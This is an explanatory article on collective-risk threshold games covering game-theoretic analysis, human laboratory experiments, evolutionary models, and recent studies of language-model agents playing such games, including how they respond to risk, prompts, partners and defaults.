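Here b is what each player stands to lose. If a flood is certain without the wall, the formula is the same as for the bridge. A lower risk has the same effect as a smaller benefit. With a threshold of three payers out of five, the pivot probability never exceeds 37.5%, so a payment is worth at most r × 15 on average. Contributing can survive only if that is more than 10, so the risk must be above two thirds. The table is for a population that starts above the tipping point, if there is one.

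| Risk of a flood without the wall | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Groups that build the wall | Average loss per household, including payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 71% | 86% | 12.9 |
| 90% | 31% | 69% | 82% | 13.4 |
| 80% | 35% | 65% | 76% | 14.1 |
| 70% | 42% | 58% | 64% | 15.8 |
| 60% | – | 0% | 0% | 24.0 |

Households lose almost twice as much when the risk is 60% as when it is 100%, because a 60% risk is too low to sustain contributions but high enough to cause large losses.

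Contributing would be worthwhile at much lower risks if the households could agree on who pays. The wall costs 30 and prevents an expected loss of r × 200 for the five households together, so the group gains from it at any risk above 15%. If three households agree to pay 10 each, any of them would lose by dropping out when r × 40 is more than 10, so the agreement holds at any risk above 25%. Between 25% and 67%, an agreement among neighbours is stable even though contributing dies out among strangers who meet at random.

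The formula assumes that everyone has the same 40 at risk, whether or not they pay. In most experiments, players pay out of the money they might lose. Paying into a failed project then costs them less on average, because they might have lost the money in the disaster anyway. If the households paid out of their 40, contributing could persist at any risk above about 54%.

### Six players and a target of €120

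Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, the players chose at the same time whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and then saw what everyone had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players took home whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it all with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. An equal share of the target was €20 per player, or €2 per round.

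| Risk of loss | Average earnings if nobody contributes | Most that a player would give in an equilibrium that meets the target | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €4 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €36 | 5 of 10 |

The limits in the third column follow from a proof by Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a paper mainly about language models playing this game. They assume that players care only about their average earnings. As in other threshold games, a group in equilibrium gives either nothing or exactly the target. When the group meets the target, a player who gave x keeps 40 − x. Giving nothing would have left that player with (1 − r) × 40 on average, so giving x is worthwhile only if x is at most r × 40. Six players can give €120 within that limit only if r is at least one half.

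At a risk of 10%, theory therefore predicts that the six players will give at most €24 between them and miss the target, and all ten groups did miss it. The players still contributed, so they ended up with less than if they had all kept their money. At 50%, the target can be met in equilibrium only if the players split it equally, which gives the same average earnings as contributing nothing. A cautious player should prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing, but only one group reached the target. At 90%, meeting the target with an equal split would earn each player €16 more on average than if nobody contributed, but half the groups still failed.

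Those groups came close to the target, but a group that misses it can expect to earn less the more it has contributed. If a group raises €114, its members have €21 left on average and a 10% chance of keeping it, for expected earnings of €2.10. They would have expected €4 if nobody had contributed. Players also have a reason to hold back, since Huynh and colleagues show that whoever gives less earns more on average than the others in the group, whether or not the group succeeds.

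The success rate at 90% risk may depend on who plays. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) ran the same game at that risk with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. All 24 groups with equal endowments met the target. They contributed more than their fair share in the early rounds and stopped once the target was safe, whereas the successful groups in the 2008 study caught up at the end. Vicens and colleagues note that other later studies also had higher success rates than the 2008 study.

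### Small groups and demanding targets

In 2011, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco published an evolutionary analysis of the game, *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*. They found that a population is more likely to coordinate on contributing if the risk is high, groups are small and the requirements for success are demanding.

Larger groups do worse because, as in the bridge game, each household is less likely to be pivotal. If the flood wall always needs payments from 60% of the group, contributing can persist only when the risk of loss is above 67% with five households, or above 96% with ten.

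The effect of a demanding target is less simple. The table keeps the group at five households and changes the number of payments needed.

| Payments needed | Risk above which contributing can survive | Tipping point if a flood is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 8% |
| 3 | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 71% |

If everyone must contribute, contributing can survive at a much lower risk than at any other target in the table. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, state this as a general result for targets of more than one contributor. But a more demanding target also raises the tipping point, as in the bridge game.

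Santos and Pacheco concluded that many local agreements in small groups are more promising than one agreement that covers most of the population. Local agreements work well for flood walls, since each village can protect itself, but less well for the climate, because a few countries that meet their own target still suffer if the rest do not. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, make this point about a later model that Pacheco and Santos helped develop, in which a subgroup that meets its own target is safe whatever the others do.

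### When to pay

These evolutionary models reduce the game to a single decision, whereas Milinski's players chose ten times and could react to one another. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) simulated the full game, with six players and ten rounds. Each player's strategy specifies, for every round, a level for the total raised so far and two contributions, one made if the total is above that level and the other if it is below. Strategies that earn more become more common, and strategies occasionally change at random.

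At a risk of 10%, contributions fell to zero. At 90%, players gave half their money on average and met the target in more than 80% of games. At high risk, the most successful players gave nothing in the first five rounds and the maximum in the last five, which adds up to exactly a fair share. Players who gave a steady amount in every round quickly lost out to players who waited and then made up the shortfall. Abou Chakra and Traulsen also started populations in which everyone behaved the same way and measured how long the behaviour lasted. At high risk, paying late was more stable than paying steadily, paying early or not paying at all.

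Waiting lets a player see what the others have done before committing money. Players can wait only because they can still contribute a whole fair share in the last five rounds. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen changed the maximum payment per round, players still started as late as they could. Contributions moved to the first half of the game when money already in the shared account earned enough interest. A game with interest may be closer to some real problems, such as cutting emissions, where starting early can reduce the total effort.

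Whether players do better to wait depends on the risk of loss. In *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) studied a game in which two players could each contribute in either of two rounds. At low risk, neither contributed. At intermediate risk, most players contributed in the first round, because some partners would contribute in the second only if they had seen a contribution in the first. At high risk, players tended to wait, because they could count on a partner who wanted to avoid the loss. When a loss was certain without enough contributions, second-round contributions were twice as common as first-round ones.

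Having several rounds helped players coordinate even though it encouraged delay. Hilbe and colleagues relate this to the economist Thomas Schelling's suggestion that two parties who distrust each other should split a large payment into small instalments, so that each can test the other's good faith while risking little. The extra rounds helped most at intermediate risk, where average earnings were lowest. Large groups were still at a disadvantage. At one risk level where pairs almost always met the target, groups of twelve typically failed.

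All of these simulations put the possible loss at the end of the game. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) also models losses that could strike in the first round, in a random round or in every round. Players did well by waiting only if they knew that the loss could come in the last round and contributions removed the risk at a sharp threshold. Otherwise they did better to contribute early, because early contributions lower the risk in every later round. When losses could recur, players contributed even if each loss would take only part of their money.

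People also seem to contribute earlier when they don't know when the group must reach its target. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) found this in an experiment described in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, but the uncertainty also led to more polarised outcomes.

### Risk that falls gradually

In Milinski's game, contributions remove none of the risk until the account reaches €120, when they remove all of it. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens if each contribution removes a little of the risk.

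Suppose each player has €40 and is certain to suffer a loss if nobody contributes, and that the risk falls linearly to zero as the average contribution rises to €20. In the equilibrium with equal contributions, each of n players gives 40/(n + 1) euros. The table shows the result for three group sizes.

| Players | Each gives | Remaining risk | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €13.33 | 33% | €17.78 |
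| 6 | €5.71 | 71% | €9.80 |
| 20 | €1.90 | 90% | €3.63 |

If each player gave €20, the risk would disappear and everyone would keep €20, whatever the size of the group. With a sharp threshold, this is an equilibrium, because a player who gives less brings back the whole risk. If the risk instead falls in a straight line as contributions rise, a player in a group of six who gives one euro less saves that euro and raises the risk by less than one percentage point. Players then free ride as they do in the linear game, although contributions don't fall all the way to zero.

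Curves between the straight line and the step produce results in between. In one of Hagel and colleagues' examples with an S-shaped curve, five players would do best to give 72% of their money but give only 44% in equilibrium. If the curve is twice as steep, they give 63%. Larger groups need a steeper curve to sustain the same contributions. Hagel and colleagues also found that players who dislike uncertain payoffs give more, and even a mild dislike can make a large difference.

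### Rich and poor players

Players who start with different amounts of money have to decide what a fair share is. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied this with 240 students, using Milinski's rules and a 50% risk. A computer made everyone's payments in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it paid €2 per round from each player's money. In unequal groups, it paid €4 per round from the money of three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" had €28 left and the "rich" had €40 when they began making their own choices. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give.

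| Groups that met the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If everyone in an unequal group gave €2 per round from then on, the rich would end up with €26 and the poor with €14. A poor player could also expect €14 by giving nothing and risking the loss, so equal payments gave the poor no reason to contribute. Successful groups solved this by having the rich pay more, so that each player gave about €20 over the whole game. In unequal groups that failed, the rich gave €12.83 in total on average, and the poor €18.17.

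Early payments by the rich seem to have mattered. In the first round in which players could choose, rich players gave €3.17 on average in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. But the generous players may have been in groups that would have succeeded anyway, since the experiment didn't assign anyone to pay early. The comparison between equal and unequal groups is also weak on its own. With ten groups of each kind, chance would produce a gap at least as large as five successes against two, in that direction, about one time in six.

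In other experiments, poorer players gave a larger share of their money. Vicens and colleagues also tested 26 groups whose six members started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. All the groups met the €120 target. Players who started with €60 gave the most, about €28 each, but that was 47% of their money. Players who started with €20 gave about €14, or 71%.

In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern online. Their 240 participants played in groups of four, in which two people had £20 and two had £10. The group needed £30, half of its total wealth, to avoid a 50% risk of losing the rest. Before playing, participants said what they thought rich and poor players should give, and these amounts would not have been enough to meet the target. During the game, poorer players consistently gave a larger share of their wealth than richer ones.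 This widened the inequality, especially in successful groups. Results were similar whether people earned their starting money through a test of effort or won it in a lottery.

Successful groups reduced inequality in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment but increased it in Malthouse and colleagues'. A likely reason is that Tavoni's poor players had less money because they had already contributed. The group could see that the rich had contributed nothing, and equal total contributions were an obvious standard to aim for. Players who simply start with less money have no earlier contributions for the others to match.

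### Messages and rewards

The pledges in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment were not binding, but they were fairly accurate, and groups whose members kept closest to them were the most likely to succeed. Even simpler messages can help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) let players in some groups answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and see one another's answers. The players were 351 students in Kunming, China, and the risk was 50%.

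| Group size | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

There were only eight groups of eleven in each condition, so the improvement in the last row amounts to about one group. The pattern of contributions is stronger evidence. Without messages, groups that fell behind tended to give up and finished far below the target, whereas with messages even the groups that failed kept trying and ended only slightly short. Habitual free riders hardly responded to the messages, so the gain came from people who were already willing to contribute and did not give up. Two repetitions, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries, had nearly the same success rates.

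Rewards for contributors can also help. Milinski and Marotzke had groups of nine try to raise €180 at a 90% risk. Some groups were divided into three subgroups, each with a target of €60. Members of a subgroup earned a bonus if it came close to its target, whether or not the whole group succeeded. Raising the subgroup's total from €58 to €60 increased each member's bonus from €4 to €8, so the last €2 was worth paying whatever the other subgroups did. These groups raised significantly more than €180 on average, and more than undivided groups. In other groups, subgroups could vote to fine one another. They did so about once per round, but this had almost no effect on contributions, perhaps because fines also fell on members who had paid their share.

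The experimenters paid for the bonuses, which stood for savings on energy bills. Sasaki and Uchida asked whether players would fund rewards themselves. Suppose some households in the flood-wall game pay a further 10 into a fund, which grows to 25 and goes to everyone in the group who paid for the wall. A single such household in a group of non-contributors pays 20 and gets 25 back, so rewarding can spread even when it is rare. Households that pay for the wall but not for the rewards then do better and displace the rewarders. If the risk is high enough for contributing to survive without rewards, the population stays at the stable mix after the fund has disappeared. At a lower risk, the population cycles through non-contributors, rewarders and ordinary contributors. Rewarding can spread this way only if the fund grows by enough to cover the cost of the wall as well.

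### When the risk responds to what people do

In the models above, the risk is fixed, but emissions make a disaster more likely and vaccinations make an epidemic less likely. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* similarly argues that perceived risk is unlikely to stay fixed while countries' policies change.

In the model by Liu and colleagues, the risk rises when few people contribute and falls when many do. One of their examples has groups of six, a target of three contributors and a cost of one tenth of what each player stands to lose. The outcome depends on how strongly non-contributors push the risk up compared with how strongly contributors push it down:

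- If the upward push is twice as strong, the population can settle at two thirds contributors and a risk of about 61%.
- If it is two thirds as strong, the risk and the share of contributors can rise and fall in a repeating cycle. A high risk brings in contributors, who lower the risk, after which people stop contributing.
- If it is half as strong, contributing always dies out, and the risk then rises to certainty.

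In the last case, surprisingly, people who do little harm by not contributing end up with the worst outcome. This happens because the risk keeps falling until the share of contributors drops to one third. At that point the average player is more likely to be in a group with too few contributors than in one with too many, so each person who stops contributing makes the remaining contributors less likely to be pivotal. More of them stop, and by the time the risk has risen again, too few remain for contributing to recover. Even in the first two cases, a population that starts with too few contributors ends up with none.

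In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) let the cost of contributing change as well. It rises when the risk is high or contributors are rare, as it might if countries had to develop clean technology alone. The state with no contributors, the highest risk and the highest cost is always stable, because a lone contributor can't meet a target that needs several, so a higher risk gives nobody a reason to start. Depending on the settings, there can be one or two other stable states in which many people contribute, and which state the population reaches depends on where it starts.

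Sometimes protection is a separate job on top of the ordinary contribution, such as running an epidemic surveillance network that works only if enough places take part. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, model this with players who can pay extra to lower everyone's risk, provided a minimum number of them do so. A player gains from doing this if the chance of completing the minimum, weighted by the risk in those groups and multiplied by the loss prevented, exceeds the extra cost. If the minimum is two or more, making protection more effective gives the first volunteer no more reason to act, because one volunteer alone has no effect. It can, however, make protection stable once enough people provide it. Improving a surveillance network may therefore help to maintain it without making it easier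 to start.

People may also not know how high the risk is. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the risk in each game is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Some players pay a small cost to learn the risk, and contribute only if it is above the level they tolerate.

The flood wall example shows why this can help. The average risk is 50%, which is too low for unconditional contributing to survive. Suppose half the households check the risk and pay only if it is above 50%. When they pay, the risk averages 75%, so a payment is worth 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 and costs 10. They pay in half of all games, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.6 per game. Zhou and colleagues found that players who check the risk spread most easily when checking is cheap and they tolerate a moderate risk. Compared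 with a population without them, contributing became more common if their tolerance was low and less common if it was high.

### A known target and an uncertain climate

Many of these studies present the game as a model of climate change, but their players know exactly how much the group must raise. Tavoni and colleagues caution that controlling emissions is much harder than coordinating on a known threshold, because many effects of warming are gradual and nobody can be sure when a catastrophe would follow. Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapses when players are unsure where the threshold is. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, random variation in the target reduced the success rate from 95% to 80%, and larger variation reduced it to 50%.

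Milinski and Marotzke defend the fixed target by arguing that governments and the media have told people about a 2 °C limit, so people may have that number in mind when they decide what to do. This is a reasonable defence of the game as a model of public attitudes, but a weaker one for governments, whose advisers know that 2.1 °C is only somewhat worse than 2 °C. A government that believes this faces something closer to Hagel and colleagues' gradual curves, under which players in large groups give very little.

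Players in the laboratory also lose their money within the hour, and everybody in the group faces the same risk. Climate damage falls partly on later generations and hits some countries much harder than others. Vicens and colleagues describe an experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues that varied both wealth and risk among the players. Groups cooperated less when the rich faced a smaller risk than the poor.

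## How AI agents play threshold games

Groups of people in Milinski's game were far more likely to reach the target when the risk was 90% than when it was 10%. Researchers now put AI agents into the same game to see whether the agents also respond to the risk. Most of these agents are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies increasingly let them act on people's behalf in tasks such as negotiating or sharing out computing power, where the result depends on what several agents do.

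### Why a threshold makes a good test

A common test fills every place in a group with copies of one model and checks whether the group does well. This test can't distinguish an agent that responds to the situation from one that always contributes the same amount. In a linear game, every contribution helps the group, so an agent that always contributes looks cooperative. In a threshold game, the same habit is sometimes wasteful. For example, if six players must contribute 120 units in total to remove a 90% risk of losing everything, they do best to contribute exactly 120, and anything more is wasted. If the risk is only 10%, they do best to contribute nothing.

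Huynh and colleagues, who also worked out the game's equilibria, tested five language models in 3,950 games. They kept Milinski's rules, under which each player had 40 units and paid 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds, but varied the risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In every round, each player received a prompt with the rules and everyone's past payments, and replied with a payment.

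The two most important situations are when the risk is zero and when nothing can change whether the group reaches the target. In both, a payment costs the payer and helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can justify it.

### The same payment at every risk

When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk. The table covers 110 games per model, ten at each risk level. Payoffs are averages over the chance of disaster, and the best possible average is 25.5.

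| Model | Average payment per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's groups reached it well before the last round and kept contributing, so its players ended up with a quarter as much as Gemini's. GPT's 70% success rate includes the ten games at zero risk, in which contributing nothing was the right choice.

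Most of the losses for Gemini, Claude and GPT came at low risk, where they paid for a target that wasn't worth reaching. At a risk of 10%, each Gemini player was sure to keep 20 units, but would have kept 36 on average if nobody had paid.

Qwen's groups failed for a different reason. Its players paid 2 units round after round, and then almost all of them paid nothing in the last one. Six players who do this raise 108 units and miss the target by 12. At a risk of 90%, they can expect to keep less than if nobody had paid. Every group that failed would have reached the target if each player had repeated its previous payment. Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so its players seem to have stopped paying because it was the last round, not because of how much was in the account.

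### Habit, caution or instructions

Strong risk aversion could explain why payments hardly changed with the risk. A player who prefers a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40 would pay a fair share even at a 10% risk, but would not pay at zero risk.

The prompt is another possible cause. Huynh and colleagues called the shared pool a "climate account", wrote that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split, but never stated the player's goal. A model that treats reaching the target as its task would contribute even when missing it carries no risk.

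Huynh and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt. Deleting the hints did not reduce any model's payments. Gemini still paid exactly 2 per round, which is easy to work out from the target, while Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 and Grok's from 35.1 to 40, everything it had. The hints had apparently kept these two models' payments lower. Most payments at zero risk also continued under neutral wording, such as "a shared account". Payments changed much more when the researchers added to the neutral wording that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

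| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A group that cares only about average earnings should pay 0, 0, 0 and 20 per player across the four columns. Much of the paying at zero risk therefore seems to happen because no goal was stated, at least for Claude, Gemini and Qwen. But even with the goal stated, only GPT moved from paying little at 10% to paying a fair share at 90%. Claude and Gemini could be following a habit or being very cautious, and these results don't show which. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal, and only in groups of identical models.

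In separate calls that did not affect the game, they also asked the models whether players would earn more on average by paying 2 in every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed as the risk rose, but their payments in the same games hardly changed. A very cautious player could give the right answer about averages and still pay, so the payments at zero risk are still better evidence of a habit than this mismatch.

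Some of the waste may come from arithmetic errors. The prompt did not show the running total, so a model had to add up everyone's past payments to find out whether the group had already reached the target.

People responded to the risk more than most of these models did. Milinski's groups all missed the target at a risk of 10%, while Gemini's groups met it at every level of risk. At high risk, the models that reliably met the target did better than Milinski's students, but at low risk they did worse than a group that kept its money. Claude, like the groups at the Barcelona fair, mostly stopped contributing once the target was safe, whereas Qwen stopped at the stage when Milinski's successful groups had caught up. Unlike the models, the students were playing for money they could take home.

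All five models are the kind a company might run in large numbers, and Huynh and colleagues used versions of Qwen and Grok that don't reason step by step before answering. Models that do reason aren't necessarily more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a linear game in which players could reward and punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models, with or without reasoning, consistently choose the selfish option in social dilemmas played once. This finding is compatible with the results on the threshold game, where not contributing isn't a dominant choice at high risk.

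### One partner who stops paying

To see how the models respond to other players, Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players in 1,000 games. The models played perfectly in 186 games, and in all of those the best choice was the fair share, which most models contributed anyway.

When the five partners never contributed, the model could not reach the 120-unit target with its own 40 units. It had no information that its partners followed a script, so it was reasonable to contribute in the early rounds to find out what they would do, but not after the target had become unreachable. After that point, Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed almost nothing, but Qwen contributed another 12.1 units on average and Grok another 11.1. When the partners always contributed 4 units each per round, the account reached the target after six rounds at the latest, and Grok contributed 16.2 units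 after it was full.

The models reacted to their partners. In games with partners who paid fixed amounts, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok, and the risk explained at most 5%. For a player that always made the best choice, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

An exact equal split fails if any one player underpays. Groups of six Gemini players never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If five players pay 20 each and the sixth stops after 18, the account ends at 118, which is 2 short of the target. Theory recommends an exact split when the risk is high, but the group then needs every player's payment in the last round. Claude and Grok players paid more than they had to, so their groups could absorb a Qwen player's missing payment.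 Of the mixed groups that included Qwen, 323 failed, and 92% of those would have succeeded if Qwen had paid 2 instead of nothing in the last round and all other payments had stayed the same.

Adding one Grok player to five Qwen players was enough for the group to reach the threshold in most games, at Grok's own expense. Other models contributed less when they were grouped with Grok. GPT contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players.

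### Which model would spread

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which models would become more common if people copied whichever agent earned most. They did this for populations of six and of thirty agents.

In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, and the player who contributes least always has the highest expected payoff. If five Gemini players and one Qwen player contribute 118 units in total, they miss the threshold and, at a risk of 90%, will probably lose what they have left. Each Gemini player has 20 units left and an expected payoff of 2, while the Qwen player has 22 left and an expected payoff of 2.2. A player comparing these payoffs would switch to Qwen, although a group of six Gemini players would have kept 20 units each.

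If a population of thirty has one Qwen player and the rest are Gemini, and groups are drawn at random, each Gemini player has only a 5 in 29 chance of being grouped with the Qwen player. Otherwise it keeps its 20. Gemini players average about 17 and the Qwen player still averages 2.2, so people would keep using Gemini. The same effect makes contributing harder to sustain in small populations.

The calculations with the real payoffs agree. In the population of six, Qwen became the most common model at all three risk levels tested. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for randomly picked models. In the population of thirty, Gemini became the most common at risks of 50% and 90%, and Qwen at 10%. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurs with as few as seven or eight agents. The ranking depends on which models are available and reverses in some cases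 when people respond only weakly to payoffs, so it is a poor forecast of which product will become most common.

In *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (June 2026), Luis Celiktemel and colleagues let the agents' prompts evolve. The agents ended up defecting when prompts were selected for individual success, but the prompts stayed cooperative when they were selected for the success of whole groups.

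### Strategies written as code

Querying a model in every round is too slow and expensive for testing groups of hundreds. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a computer program, which can play any number of games and which a user could read before deploying it. For each game, they collected 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies from each of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

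One of Willis and colleagues' games has a threshold, and they call it a collective-risk dilemma. In each of 20 rounds, a player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and everyone gets 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Despite the name, the game involves no chance. It works like the bridge example, with b = 2, c = 1 and a threshold of half the group.

Groups did best when about half of their strategies were collective. With a larger share, too many players contributed, because collective strategies contributed in 70% to 91% of possible situations, depending on the model. With a smaller share, groups began to miss the threshold, and results worsened faster in larger groups.

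Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an agent built from one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Users compared their earnings with those of another user chosen at random and tended to copy the model and attitude that had earned more. The table shows the population after about 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. The score is 0% for the worst total the group could earn and 100% for the best.

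| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a collective strategy | 18% | 9% |
| Users with a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategy | 38% | 80% |
| Score in the threshold game | 57% | 23% |

The worst outcome in this game is for the group to fall one contributor short in every round, so that nearly half its members contribute for nothing. A group in which nobody ever contributes therefore scores above 0%. For a group of 64 that score is 24%, so the large groups did about as well as if nobody had contributed. For a group of four it is 14%, so the small groups, at 57%, did much better. In the linear game, groups of 64 scored only 4%, but that is slightly above the 0% that a group without contributors scores there.

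Under the replicator equation, contributing would die out in groups of both sizes if players met once and always made the same choice. A contribution is worth its cost only if it has at least a 50% chance of deciding whether the group reaches the threshold. This chance never exceeds 44% in groups of four that need two contributors, or about 10% in groups of 64 that need 32. The small groups presumably did better because the programs could react to one another over 20 rounds. Even the selfish strategies contributed in about a fifth of the possible situations.

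Real users don't always know how much other people's assistants earn, and they may stay with a familiar brand. The simulation by Willis and colleagues included neither possibility. Its exact results depended on how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, but larger groups fared worse throughout.

### What agents see, and what their interface suggests

An operator who can't change the payoffs may still be able to choose what the agents know about one another. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. In their threshold game, each agent could give up to 20 tokens per round to a project that paid nothing until the group had given 800 tokens in total. After that, it paid every agent 40 tokens in each remaining round. The agents didn't know the threshold at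 the start, but after each round they learned how many tokens were still missing.

Ilami and Heydari varied how many of 90 possible links connected the agents, where each link lets one agent see another's past payments. Without links, the group earned 3,628 tokens on average, with later rounds counting slightly less. Average earnings fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with somewhat more links, and fell to 2,793 when every agent could see every other. That was little more than the roughly 2,570 tokens a group that never contributed would have earned. A group that gave everything for the first four rounds and nothing afterwards would have earned more than 5,400.

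Their explanation is that agents tend to copy what they see. In a threshold game, copying can help a group pass the target together, but it can also spread low payments. The dip and recovery fit this explanation, but results varied widely between runs at intermediate numbers of links, and each setting had only twelve runs.

The arrangement of the links also mattered. With 40 links, the worst network in the threshold game split the agents into two tight clusters joined by a bridge. On Szolnoki and Perc's grid, clusters protected contributors because players in successful patches earned more and others copied them. The AI agents never saw one another's earnings, so a cluster could only reinforce what its members were already doing. Agents built on other models may copy less.

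Small features of an interface, such as a default value that the user can change, can also shift contributions. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven language models in a game where four players each give between 0 and 30 tokens and lose what they gave if the group total is below 60. Each model made one choice, with a suggested contribution of 0, 15 or 30 tokens or with no suggestion. The researchers measured how much the suggestion raised the probability that the model would choose exactly that number.

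A neutrally worded suggestion raised the probability by 41 percentage points on average, but one that invited the model to "select whatever number you prefer" raised it by only 15. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 hardly reacted to any suggestion in this game, while a neutrally worded one added 96 points for Llama 3.3. GPT-5.4 did follow defaults in a second game, about taking from a shared resource, so a model that resists suggestions in one game may follow them in another.

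A threshold makes this sensitivity matter more. If four copies of a model that follows suggestions are all shown a suggestion of 15, they reach the threshold of 60 exactly, but if they are all shown 0, they get nothing. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured single choices rather than group play, so they could not observe whether agents would abandon a bad default after a failed round.

### People who let an agent play for them

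Before researchers tested language models in this game, they studied people who handed their decisions to much simpler programs. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues used Milinski's game with a 90% risk in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), and published the experiment in 2022 as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

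In one treatment, 90 participants each picked one of five programs, labelled only with letters. Three programs paid the same amount every round (0, 2 or 4). The "compensator" paid only if the other five players had given 10 or less in the previous round, and the "reciprocal" program paid only if they had given 10 or more. In a second treatment, 48 participants set up their own program by choosing a first payment, a cut-off for the others' payments, and what to pay above, at and below it.

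| Who played | Groups | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 12 | 67% |
| Programs that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that people set up | 8 | 87.5% |

In total, 20 of the 23 groups of programs playing for their owners succeeded, against 8 of the 12 groups of people. The groups are few, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in this direction about one time in six. One possible reason for the improvement is that a program commits its owner in advance, so the owner can't stop contributing out of anger or fear when others give little.

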